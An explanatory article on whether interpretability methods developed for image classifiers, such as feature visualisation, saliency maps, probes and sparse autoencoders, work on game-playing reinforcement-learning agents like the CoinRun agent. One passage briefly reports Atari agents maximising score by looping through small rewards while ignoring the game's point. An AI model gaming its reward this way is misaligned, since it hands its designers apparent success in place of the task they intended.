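# Do interpretability methods from image classifiers work on reinforcement-learning agents that play games?

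## Image classifiers, game-playing agents and the methods in question

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes internally. Researchers developed many of its methods on image classifiers, networks that take in a photograph and output a label such as "tabby cat". Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent, a network that acts in an environment, very often a game, and learns from a numerical reward. An agent that plays from the screen also starts by processing an image, often with the same kinds of layers as a classifier, so researchers have tried the same methods on agents since at least 2016. Agents may be harder to interpret, however, because their inputs depend on their own actions and their outputs concern the future.

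### A network that labels images

A digital image is a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters over this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights, adds the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is an activation, the number that a unit in the network outputs for a given input. Applying one filter at every position produces a grid of activations called a channel, and a layer has from a dozen to several hundred channels.

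The next layer repeats the operation on those channels instead of on the pixels, so a filter can respond to a corner, where two edges meet, even if no earlier filter does. Pooling steps between layers merge neighbouring positions, so deeper layers work on a coarser grid in which each unit covers more of the picture. The network ends with dense layers, in which every unit takes input from all the activations of the previous layer. The last one has one output per label, and a fixed formula turns those outputs into probabilities.

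An image classifier learns from a fixed set of images that people have labelled. For each image, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the correct label more probable. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should detect. Researchers use the word "feature" for any property of the input that those layers come to represent, either as a single channel or as a direction in activation space, which is a particular weighted mix of channels.

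### A network that plays

An agent playing a game receives rewards instead of labels. At each time step, it receives an observation, typically the current screen, and picks an action, typically a button press. The game then returns the next observation and a reward, which in arcade games is usually the change in score. An episode is one playthrough, from the reset to the end of the game or level. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent observes.

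Training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, except that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the return from time t is

R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

and the value function is the network's estimate of the average return from the present situation. Reward and good play can come apart. In some Atari games, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out, an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards while it ignores what a human player would call the point of the game. Anyone who interprets an agent has to allow for that.

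Two families of training algorithm dominate this literature. One is Q-learning, which estimates an action value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, a convolutional network that outputs this value for every available action at once. Apart from some random exploratory moves, the agent takes the action with the highest value. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards a target, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′. Because the target includes the network's own estimates, it changes during training, whereas a classifier's labels are fixed. The training examples come from a replay memory of the last million frames, so that one recent stretch of play doesn't dominate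 them.

Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together, often as two sets of outputs from one network. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the common choice, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy first plays for a fixed number of steps in several copies of the game. The algorithm then estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better things went than the value function had predicted, and shifts probability towards actions with a positive advantage and away from the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, for instance 20 per cent. The updated policy then plays on and collects new frames. Frames that an agent collects in its own play are called on-policy data, and their mix changes whenever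 the policy does. An interpreter can try to explain both a PPO agent's choice of action and its value forecast, whereas a DQN agent only forecasts a value for each action and chooses the action with the highest.

### The games

Much of the early work used games for the Atari 2600 console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of them, and about 60 became the standard benchmark. The usual agent receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84×84 pixels and converted to greyscale. Having several frames lets it detect which way things are moving. Its network has three convolutional layers followed by a dense one. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, released agents with that architecture for 55 games and seven training algorithms, so that others could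 compare them without training their own. The console's memory is 1,024 bits and holds the true state of the game, so researchers can check what a network represents against it.

The test bed's weakness is that its episodes vary little. Every game starts in the same state, and in the original version the state and the action fully determined what came next. Machado and colleagues observe that an agent can therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of button presses. They recommend "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action whatever the agent chooses. This makes play less predictable, but the scenes remain nearly the same from one episode to the next.

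In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games in which a program generates each level at random. The layout, the artwork, the position of objects and the moment when enemies appear can all vary. In every game, the agent receives a 64×64 colour frame and chooses from 15 actions. In their experiments, agents that always met the levels in the same order appeared to become competent over the first several, but when the order became random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the levels in general. With randomly drawn levels, agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 before they played new levels as well as they played familiar ones. One of the games, Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese in mazes of 3×3 to 25×25 cells, has since become a subject of interpretability research.

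Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper has to push boxes onto marked squares. The keeper cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Playing well requires planning many moves ahead, so the game is good for testing whether a network represents moves the agent has not made yet.

The question also covers board games, although the network does not receive them as images. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) starts with the March 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program that combined deep reinforcement learning with a search through possible continuations, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1. Programs of this type typically receive the board as a stack of grids. In chess, for example, the grid for white knights has a 1 on each square that holds a white knight. This input has no edges or textures to detect, and a picture optimised to excite a unit has no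 natural appearance, but probes and interventions need no change.

### The CoinRun agent

The running example from here on is a 2020 agent that plays CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game, which later became the first member of the Procgen suite. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. In between are stationary circular saws, enemies that pace back and forth, boxes, and chasms with lava at the bottom. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward, which is a fixed amount.

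That single reward makes the value function unusually easy to interpret. Up to a constant, it estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted by the time it will take. The discount factor is 0.999 per step. A good player finishes a level in 50 to 500 steps, so at the start, certain success is worth between about 0.95 and 0.61 of the full reward. With a factor of 0.99, the coin would have had almost no effect on the value at the start of the longest levels, because it would have been worth less than a hundredth of the full reward there.

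The agent's network receives one 64×64 colour frame at a time and has no memory. A single frame would not show which way the character is moving, so this version of the game adds two squares in the top left corner whose shades of grey encode horizontal and vertical speed. The Procgen version omits these squares, which Cobbe and colleagues say makes the game significantly harder. The network has five convolutional layers, one with 16 channels and four with 32, followed by dense layers of 256, 512 and 10 units. One of the ten final outputs is the value estimate, and the other nine give the policy, one for each available action. Three of those actions do nothing and are there because the game shares an interface with other games. After about 2 billion time steps of PPO, the agent failed roughly 1 level in 200.

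Its designers wanted the network to be easy to interpret. They started from IMPALA, a common network design for agents, cut the convolutional layers from 12 to 5, and removed the shortcut connections that let information skip a layer. They hoped to avoid a noticeable loss of performance, though the smaller network seemed to need larger training batches to play equally well. The resulting agent plays well and is fairly easy to study, so methods that work on it may not work on an agent designed only to win.

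### The methods

Feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to. One version starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation. The other searches real inputs, which for an agent are game frames, for those that activate the unit most. These are called dataset examples.

Attribution divides a network's output among the inputs or activations that produced it. If an agent's value estimate is 0.9, an attribution might assign +0.3 to the coin and -0.1 to a nearby enemy. A saliency map shows these numbers as colours or brightness over the image.

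A single channel is not always the most meaningful unit, so two further methods describe a layer's activations in terms of combinations of channels. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) takes a table of activations, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel, and approximates it as a sum of a few non-negative patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, with more entries than the layer has units, and describes each input using only a few of them. The dictionary is larger than the layer because, under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has units, so single units mix several meanings.

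A probe is a simple model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a layer's activations, such as whether an enemy is on the screen or where a box will end up. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it.

An intervention addresses that gap. The researcher changes an activation or a weight, for instance by setting a channel to zero, and measures how the behaviour changes.

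### What the methods found in InceptionV1

People tend to compare other classifiers with InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a Google network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) includes optimised images for all of its channels, and Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI later examined its early layers neuron by neuron. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, their findings in the first five layers include detectors for boundaries and simple shapes such as curves, circles and spirals, then detectors for eyes and crude ones for very small heads.

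The curve detectors are the best documented. Each responds most to curves of one orientation and less and less as the curve turns away from it, and together they cover all orientations. According to *Curve Detectors*, brightness, texture and colour don't affect their responses. The network developed these units even though it was trained only to label images correctly. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes curves as a natural feature for a vision system, and one that is easy to imagine the network building from edge detectors in earlier layers. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers worked out from the weights how the network builds its curve detectors, then made artificial curve neurons by hand on the same principles. These responded to test curves much as the originals did, over a range of radii and orientations.

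Some neurons in InceptionV1 are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and split some of these neurons into features that each respond more consistently to one thing. The autoencoders also revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set.

### Three tests of transfer

A method can "work" on agents in more than one sense, and papers do not always specify which. Almost every method passes the weakest test, which is whether it runs and gives output. A network trained by gradient descent has gradients from which to compute a saliency map, and NMF will factorise a table of non-negative activations whether or not the factors mean anything.

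A stricter test is whether people can interpret the output. For a set of dataset examples, this means that one person can say what the examples have in common and a second person would say the same. This is a matter of judgement, and the judges usually know the game, which makes it easy for them to invent an explanation. A saliency map with a bright patch over an enemy looks right to anyone who knows that enemies are dangerous, even if the enemy had nothing to do with the agent's choice. Ratings are more reliable when several people make them independently, without knowing which network they are looking at.

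The most important test of an interpretation is whether it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the network or the game. If a channel seems to detect saws, an agent without that channel should run into saws more often but deal with enemies about as well as before. If the coin accounts for a high value estimate, the estimate should fall when the coin disappears. Games suit such checks because they are programs that an experimenter can rerun with one thing changed. How easy this is depends on the test bed. Procgen's code is public, but Such and colleagues note that changing the rules of an Atari game means learning to program in 6502 assembly code, the low-level language of the console's processor. They settled for adding noise to the observations.

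A correct prediction is strong evidence for the reading, particularly if the prediction is specific and could easily have been wrong. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the reading may be false, the network may carry the same information in a second place that the edit did not touch, or the edit may have produced activations that never occur in normal play. In the last case, the agent's behaviour after the edit is weak evidence of how it works without the edit.

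## How an agent's network differs from a classifier's

An agent's convolutional layers do the same arithmetic as a classifier's, but the networks differ in where their inputs come from, what their outputs refer to and how their training targets behave. Each difference causes problems for particular interpretability methods. According to *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022), techniques for analysing networks are hard to import into reinforcement learning from other fields because actions have delayed consequences and successive observations resemble each other.

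### The agent's behaviour selects its data

Someone studying a classifier picks a set of photographs, and that set stays the same whatever the network outputs. An agent's actions determine which frames it sees next. The usual way to describe the resulting mix is the discounted visitation distribution, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines for a policy π as

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s | π), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

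Here P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that an agent following π is in situation s at step t. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. Frames sampled evenly from an agent's play are not discounted, but they depend on the policy in the same way.

Suppose every episode of a game starts with a 20-step corridor that forks into a left room and a right room, each of which takes 80 steps to cross. Policy A turns left in 95 per cent of episodes and policy B in 5 per cent. If p is the probability of turning left, the left room's share of d is p·(γ^20 − γ^100), which is 19 times as large for A as for B, whatever γ is. In an evenly drawn sample, the left room accounts for 76 per cent of A's frames and 4 per cent of B's.

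Suppose also that the two agents have identical convolutional layers and differ only in the last layer, which picks the action. One channel responds strongly in the left room and only faintly to a few things elsewhere. It computes the same thing in both agents, but an interpreter who looks at its top dataset examples may label it differently in each. If the interpreter records ten episodes of B, there is a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) that B never enters the left room. In that case, the top examples show only the things in the corridor or the right room that the channel responds to faintly.

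The choice of frames also affects the dictionary a method learns. NMF minimises the total squared error over all the frames, so leaving this channel out adds about 19 times as much error with A's frames as with B's. If the factorisation has only a few patterns, the left room may get its own pattern with A's frames but not with B's. A sparse autoencoder can usually absorb a channel's average into a constant, so the error from omitting the channel depends on how much it varies around that average. This reduces the ratio to about 5, which may still determine whether the dictionary includes the feature.

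The language model BERT has this problem too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons that appear to encode one simple concept but don't. In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated a certain neuron seemed to be about the meanings of song titles. With the network unchanged, the neuron's top examples from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles, and a third dataset suggested yet another interpretation. The paper recommends using several datasets. For an agent, that would mean collecting frames from several policies, perhaps including one that acts at random.

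Unlike a classifier's test images, the frames an agent sees can change when someone edits its network. If removing a channel makes the agent turn right instead of left, the average activations of many other channels will change simply because the agent is in a different room. Running the original and edited networks on the same recorded frames removes this effect, but it can't show how the edited agent plays.

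Successive frames are also correlated, which is a smaller difficulty. The ten frames that most strongly activate a channel may all come from one jump and so provide little more information than one frame would. Taking at most one frame per episode helps.

### The outputs concern the future

A classifier's label, such as "tabby cat", describes something in the photograph, while an agent's value estimate predicts the reward that will come after the frame. With CoinRun's discount factor of 0.999, a coin 10 steps away is worth 0.999^10 = 0.990 of the reward, and a coin 100 steps away is worth 0.905. Two frames that look almost the same may therefore need different values if the coin is off the screen in both but much further away in one. A stretch of flat ground and a climb over boxes should get the same value if each is 100 steps from the coin.

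These figures assume that the agent always reaches the coin. If it dies on the way half the time, a coin 10 steps away is worth only 0.495. The correct value of a frame therefore depends on how well the agent plays, unlike the correct label of a photograph, which is the same for every classifier.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, another Procgen game, where the goal is always somewhere to the right. The opening frames of two levels show the same objects in the same places and differ only in their colours and background patterns. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The reward is 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening frames are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. The correct move is the same in both, but a network trained on a limited set of levels can predict these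 values more accurately by associating a black background with a short level. The agent, which had trained on 200 levels, gave the shorter one a higher value.

This makes attribution easy to misread. A saliency map that highlights the background may describe the value function correctly, but it will look wrong to anyone who expects it to highlight coins and enemies. Feature visualisation is hard to use on a unit that tracks "about 100 steps to go", because the frames that activate it most may have no visible property in common, and no optimised picture can show the remaining time. Probes are better suited to this, because a researcher can record how long each episode lasted and train a probe to predict that number.

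The policy and the value function also need different information, although in the CoinRun agent both read from the same layers. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on Procgen with separate networks for the two and measured the mutual information between each network's features and several quantities. Mutual information is how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The table gives the change in mutual information relative to a shared network.

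| What the features give information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the frame comes from | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive frames | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are successive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features therefore contain much more information about how situations follow one another than the actor's, which lose almost all of it. Garcin and colleagues explain why with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and must accept or reject each one. The most compact representation that still supports the best policy has only two states, one per action. Parts with quite different shapes end up in the same state, and the current state gives no information about the next one. The top examples for "reject" would be assorted parts with nothing in common except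 that the agent should reject them.

In a shared network, a channel may matter a great deal to the value and hardly at all to the choice of action, or the reverse, so an attribution for the value doesn't explain the choice of action. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the critic's error dominates during training, the shared layers may become good at predicting value but poor at improving the policy. Raileanu and Fergus point out that earlier attempts to split the network made training much worse, because the policy's own learning signal is sparse and noisy. To split it, they had to give the policy network a second task, predicting the advantage, which varies less with the time left in the episode than the value does.

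### A single frame is often not enough

*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) points out that a single Atari screen often doesn't determine the state of the game, so the usual agent receives four. In Mnih and colleagues' network, each first-layer filter covers 8×8 pixels in all four frames and so has 256 weights. If its weights are positive for the newest frame and negative for the oldest, the filter responds to change, which a single image can't show.

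When an agent's network takes four frames as input, an image optimised for one of its units has to be a sequence of four frames. Unless something constrains the optimisation, a ball may jump between four unrelated places, which could never happen in the game. Anyone using a saliency method that erases objects must also choose which frames to erase them from. Erasing the ball from only the newest frame makes it seem to vanish in mid-flight, whereas erasing it from all four shows what the agent would do if there had been no ball. The results may differ, and neither is obviously the one an interpreter wants.

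Recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next, raise a harder problem. Their activations depend on the hidden state h as well as on the observation o,

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t)

so the same frame can produce different activations on different occasions. A dataset example has to include the preceding frames, and an experiment that feeds in a frame on its own has to supply some hidden state to go with it. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* illustrates what excites its recurrent units with pictures that superimpose the last ten frames, the most recent ones brightest. That works for short events such as a ball hitting a paddle, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a recurrent Sokoban agent storing its future moves in the hidden state, and no overlay of past frames shows those.

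The CoinRun agent has no memory and reads its velocity from the two grey squares, so a single frame determines every activation and none of these problems arises. But without memory, the agent has no information about a saw while an enemy is hiding it. Results on this agent also can't show how well the same methods work on agents with memory.

### Few kinds of object, in fixed places

Photographs of cats vary in lighting, pose, background and distance, so a classifier can't reliably recognize cats by matching exact pixels. A CoinRun frame contains a few kinds of object, and the game draws them from a small set of fixed images. To find a coin, the agent's network may only need to detect a small pattern of yellow and dark pixels that appears nowhere else in the game.

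A filter that uses such a shortcut to detect coins works on every frame the agent will see. But feature visualisation by optimisation searches all possible images, most of which are nothing like a CoinRun frame. The filter may respond to many of these as strongly as to a coin, so the resulting picture may not look like one. This is one reason for the diversity hypothesis, the conjecture that interpretable features arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level.

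The layout is also more rigid than in photographs. In CoinRun, the character is always in the centre of the screen, the velocity squares are always in the top left corner, and coins never appear in the left half. A filter that detects coins on the right of the screen also runs over the velocity squares. It can respond to both because the later dense layers have separate weights for each position and can treat the two signals differently. One combination of channels in the CoinRun agent responds strongly to coins and also to the left velocity square when it is white, which means that the character is moving right at full speed.

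This combination looks like a mixture of unrelated things if you see only its top examples, similar to the ambiguous neurons in InceptionV1. Sorting the examples by position shows that it has a clear meaning at each place. An interpreter who ignores position may therefore think a feature is harder to understand than it is, or may miss half of what it does if all the examples happen to show coins. Fixed layouts also make certain objects appear together, which makes it hard to tell from attribution how much each object contributes.

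### Targets that move during training

The changing targets of Q-learning leave traces in the network. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that many units in DQN agents gradually go silent. They give unit i the score

s_i = (mean of |h_i| over the inputs) ÷ (the same mean, averaged over all units in the layer)

where h_i is the unit's activation. An average unit scores 1, and a unit counts as dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold τ. In DQN agents playing Atari games, the share of units with a score of zero rose steadily during training.

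To find out why units become dormant, the experimenters trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed, but rose sharply each time the labels were reshuffled during training. The experimenters then trained agents on a fixed set of recorded Atari play, so that the frames no longer depended on the policy. Dormant units still accumulated, but their number fell once the targets were fixed as well. This is good evidence that moving targets cause dormancy more than changing frames do. Doubling or quadrupling the width of the network left the percentage of dormant units about the same.

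Feature visualisation can't work on a completely silent unit, but such a unit also has no effect on the agent's play. Sokar and colleagues removed such units during training, and performance didn't suffer. An interpreter can skip them if they really are silent. With a threshold above zero, though, whether a unit counts as dormant depends on the frames. Suppose that the average unit in the left-room channel's layer is active half the time, and as strongly as the channel is when active. The channel then scores 0.76/0.5 = 1.52 with policy A and 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 with policy B. At a threshold of 0.1, which Sokar and colleagues use for most of their later experiments, it is dormant in B, even though it works perfectly whenever B turns left.

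Later work has found dormant units in other agents but has also questioned how much they reveal about a network's ability to learn. *AltNet* (2025) reports a steady increase in dormant units in an agent trained with SAC, an actor-critic method, and notes that the return curve doesn't always show the network's decline. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no significant deterioration in small networks with a modern design, though the share of dormant units in the critic rose in large ones. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that low activity fails to identify the units that have stopped learning in networks with shortcut connections and layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations. It uses the size of the gradients instead. *Stagnant Neuron*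 (2026) also proposes a replacement measure, for games with several agents. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) treats the cause of networks losing the ability to learn as an open question.

All of this research is about whether a network can keep learning, not whether people can interpret it. A unit that no longer learns may still be active and have a clear meaning. The evidence also comes mainly from methods other than PPO, so the CoinRun agent may not have many dormant units.

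What a unit represents may also change during training, so that a label from one stage no longer fits at the next. Wang and colleagues found mildly reassuring evidence on this. They trained DQN agents in a small maze with different extra learning tasks and activation functions, and tracked six properties of one layer. These included sparsity, the share of units with zero activation, and "dynamics awareness", which is high when successive situations have more similar activations than situations picked at random. The properties mostly settled at about the same time as the return. They took the test frames from a random policy, so changes in the agent's behaviour couldn't have altered the sample.

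Stable averages don't guarantee stable features, however, because two units could swap meanings without changing any of the six numbers. The properties also behave differently from game to game. In an Atari agent called Rainbow, an improved DQN, training raised dynamics awareness in Freeway but lowered it in Breakout and Space Invaders. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is because the cars in Freeway move regardless of what the agent does, whereas a successful agent in the other two games destroys most of what is on the screen. Drift is mainly a problem for comparing different stages of training, since a finished agent's weights no longer change.

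### Reasons for optimism

Once training is over, an agent without memory is a fixed function from an image to a few numbers, like a classifier. The two often share a design as well. For example, Sokar and colleagues also tested DQN with the IMPALA network, which is a ResNet, a type of network that researchers developed for classifying images. The mathematics of attribution and NMF doesn't depend on how the network learned its weights. The differences above affect which frames to use and how to interpret the results, and a careful researcher can allow for many of them.

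Game-playing agents can also be much smaller. The CoinRun agent has 144 convolutional channels, compared with several thousand in InceptionV1, so one person can look at all of them. This advantage is less clear if the superposition hypothesis is right, because each unit in a smaller network may represent more features.

The biggest advantage of studying a game-playing agent is the simulator. A researcher with access to a game's code can start an episode in the left room, repaint the background of a Ninja level or move the coin 90 steps further away. They can also run the agent many times from the same situation and compare its average return with its value estimate. On Atari, they can use the console's memory to sort frames by situation instead of labelling them by hand.

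These options largely solve the problem of the two rooms, since a researcher can collect as many frames from each room as needed. But if a policy never enters the left room, frames from that room show how the network responds to unfamiliar input, which may have little to do with how the agent plays.

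## Feature visualisation with optimised images and with real frames

To show what activates a unit in a classifier, researchers often generate an image by optimisation instead of finding an existing one. This has mostly failed on game-playing agents, while searching through real game frames has worked fairly well. The clearest comparison comes from the game CoinRun, where researchers tried both methods on the same layer of the same network.

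### How to optimise an image

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. Activation maximisation does the reverse. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains, it freezes the trained weights and changes the image. If a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives image x, the method looks for

x* = argmax a(x)

which is the image with the highest activation. The search starts from random noise. The algorithm that computes weight changes during training can also compute the gradient ∂a/∂x. This contains one number for each colour value of each pixel, namely how fast the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. Every value then moves a little in the direction that raises the activation,

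x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η is a small step size, and the process repeats until the activation is high enough or a set number of steps is over. According to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), this finds only a local maximum. No small change would improve the image, but a completely different one might excite the unit more.

For a filter in the first layer, the search is trivial. The activation is a weighted sum of pixels, so the gradient is simply the filter's weights, whatever the image, and the result is a high-contrast picture of the filter. In deeper layers, the gradient depends on the current image and has to pass back through every earlier layer. There, an unconstrained search tends to end in speckled patterns that excite the unit but don't look like anything. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical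 Features* (2025) gives the general form, which for a single unit is

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λ·R(x) ]

The regulariser R(x) is large for implausible images, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. One common regulariser, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle. Jitter has a similar effect without a penalty. It shifts the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step, so a pattern survives only if it still excites the unit after moving. *Learned Features* also lists small rotations, changes of scale, and priors from a generative network, which limit the search to images the network can produce.

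According to *Feature Visualization*, the images for successive layers of GoogLeNet contain edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. People hoped to see the same progression in agents.

### Attempts on Atari agents

Such and colleagues connected their collection of Atari agents to Lucid, a library for visualising networks. They optimised stacks of four 84×84 frames, usually with jitter alone. For some images they added total variation and a penalty that sets pixels to zero unless they contribute to the activation.

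The images for first-layer units looked like edge detectors. The third-layer images came from agents that play Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots at enemies and has to surface for air. These images seemed to show particular kinds of object, combinations of objects, and blinking, which can appear because the input contains four frames. The images for Pong contained vertical lines and small shapes like balls. One of the images for six units in the dense layers of two Freeway agents seemed to contain the lanes of the road.

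Results for the output units depended on the training algorithm. A Rainbow agent predicts a probability for each of many possible returns, so one of its outputs is the probability of a very low return. The image optimised for that output seemed to show the position of the submarine and the seabed. A DQN agent's outputs are average returns, and neither maximising nor minimising them produced a readable image.

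This is fairly weak evidence that the method works. Anyone who knows Pong will easily see a vertical line as a paddle, and Such and colleagues say that the Pong images need further checking. They also tuned the penalties for the third-layer Seaquest images by hand to make the images look better. Their comparisons of optimised images with real frames gave mixed results. One Rainbow unit's image contained blinking objects, and the unit responded most to frames in which the submarine was blinking and about to run out of oxygen. Another unit's image was hard to interpret, but the real frames showed that the unit responded most when the submarine was near the surface.

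*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) reports a clearer failure. Rupprecht and colleagues optimised images for a DQN agent and tried total variation, Gaussian blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping. The search kept producing fooling examples, which are images that drive the output high but resemble no frame of the game. This agrees with Such and colleagues' result for DQN outputs. Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that the agent's learned features are not complex enough to produce a meaningful image.

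### The attempt on CoinRun

The most thorough attempt to visualise features with optimised images used an agent trained to play CoinRun. Researchers compared images for the first three channels of a layer in the agent with those for a layer in GoogLeNet. The first-layer images were of similar quality, as you'd expect when the best image is a picture of the filter. For the agent's third convolutional layer, optimisation produced only featureless clouds of colour, although real frames showed that the layer contained detectors for coins and saws.

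They then varied almost every part of the method:

- They made the jitter larger and smaller. A unit in that layer covers a patch 24 pixels wide, so their standard jitter of up to 8 pixels could move the pattern by a third of its width, but smaller shifts didn't help. They considered rotation and scaling less appropriate because objects in the game never appear rotated or at a different size.
- The middle of the images tended towards black, white and fully saturated colours. A penalty on the first layer's activations shrank this region but made the images no easier to read.
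- Instead of exciting one unit, they tried to produce a caricature, an image whose activations line up as closely as possible with those of a reference frame and are as large as possible. Caricatures are often among the easiest visualisations to get working on a classifier.
- They also optimised images for combinations of channels that had clear meanings when they looked at real frames.
- To give the agent more varied visual experience, they retrained it with randomly generated artwork and added noise to its frames, both independently for each pixel and in larger patches.

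None of this noticeably improved the images. The researchers also briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

Their explanation is that CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability, so the filters can rely on shortcuts, such as small arrangements of pixels, that are only reliable on frames of the game. Some independent observations fit this. The agent's early features seem to consist mostly of memorised colour combinations, and a curved yellow-brown shape in the background once raised the value estimate because the network treated it as a coin. Rupprecht and colleagues explain the Atari agents' behaviour similarly.

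This explanation has only been tested indirectly. If visual shortcuts are the problem, retraining with random artwork and noise should have made them less useful and improved the images. The images didn't improve, and the researchers suggested that shortcuts were still good enough to play the modified game. That may well be true, but then the experiment couldn't have counted against the explanation. A better test would be to train an agent on a task that requires telling similar-looking objects apart and check whether its images become readable. Another would be to find the pixel pattern that a coin detector supposedly relies on, paste it into an empty frame and see whether the detector responds. Nobody seems to have published either experiment.

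The method's tuning may also be part of the problem. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that researchers tuned most of its design choices for GoogLeNet. To treat other classifiers fairly, they had to choose the number of steps and the strength of one regulariser separately for each network. Their results also suggest that adversarial training deserved more attention, because optimised images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people considerably more than those for an ordinary one.

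### Searching among plausible frames

Rupprecht and colleagues avoided the problem by searching only among images that look like the game. They trained a variational autoencoder on 10,000 frames from the agent's play, with one action in ten chosen at random. Its encoder network compresses a frame into a point in a 100-dimensional latent space, and its decoder network g turns the point back into a frame.

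An ordinary autoencoder is poorly suited to this task because it minimises the average error over all pixels, and Pong's ball occupies hardly any of them. The training loss therefore gave more weight to errors in the regions that a saliency map marked as important to the agent. It also penalised any difference between the agent's outputs for the original frame and for its reconstruction. As a check, agents played while seeing only reconstructions. The table gives their average scores over 20 runs.

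| What the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructions, ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructions, weighted errors only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions, weighted errors and matching outputs | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong and Atlantis, the reconstructions preserve what the agent needs. The Q*bert agent loses half its score with reconstructed frames, so the reconstructions must leave out or distort something the agent uses, and images from that decoder may not show it.

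Once the decoder is ready, the search adjusts a latent point x instead of individual pixels. It minimises

E(x) = T(q) + α·R(x)

where q stands for the values that the agent gives to its actions in the frame g(x), and R(x) keeps x in the region the decoder has learned to use. The user chooses the target T. Suppose you want situations that are both promising and dangerous, so that one action has a high value and another a low one. This requires a large gap between the highest and lowest values. The plain maximum responds to only one action at a time, so Rupprecht and colleagues use a smooth version,

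M(q) = Σ q_i·e^(β·q_i) ÷ Σ e^(β·q_i)

which approaches the maximum as β grows. For three actions worth 1, 5 and 9, with β = 1, it gives 8.93. The corresponding smooth minimum is 1.07, so the gap is about 7.9.

In Kung Fu Master, this search produced frames in which the player had enemies on both sides and little health left. In Seaquest, it produced frames in which the submarine was low on oxygen or close to enemies, which are worth points but can destroy it.

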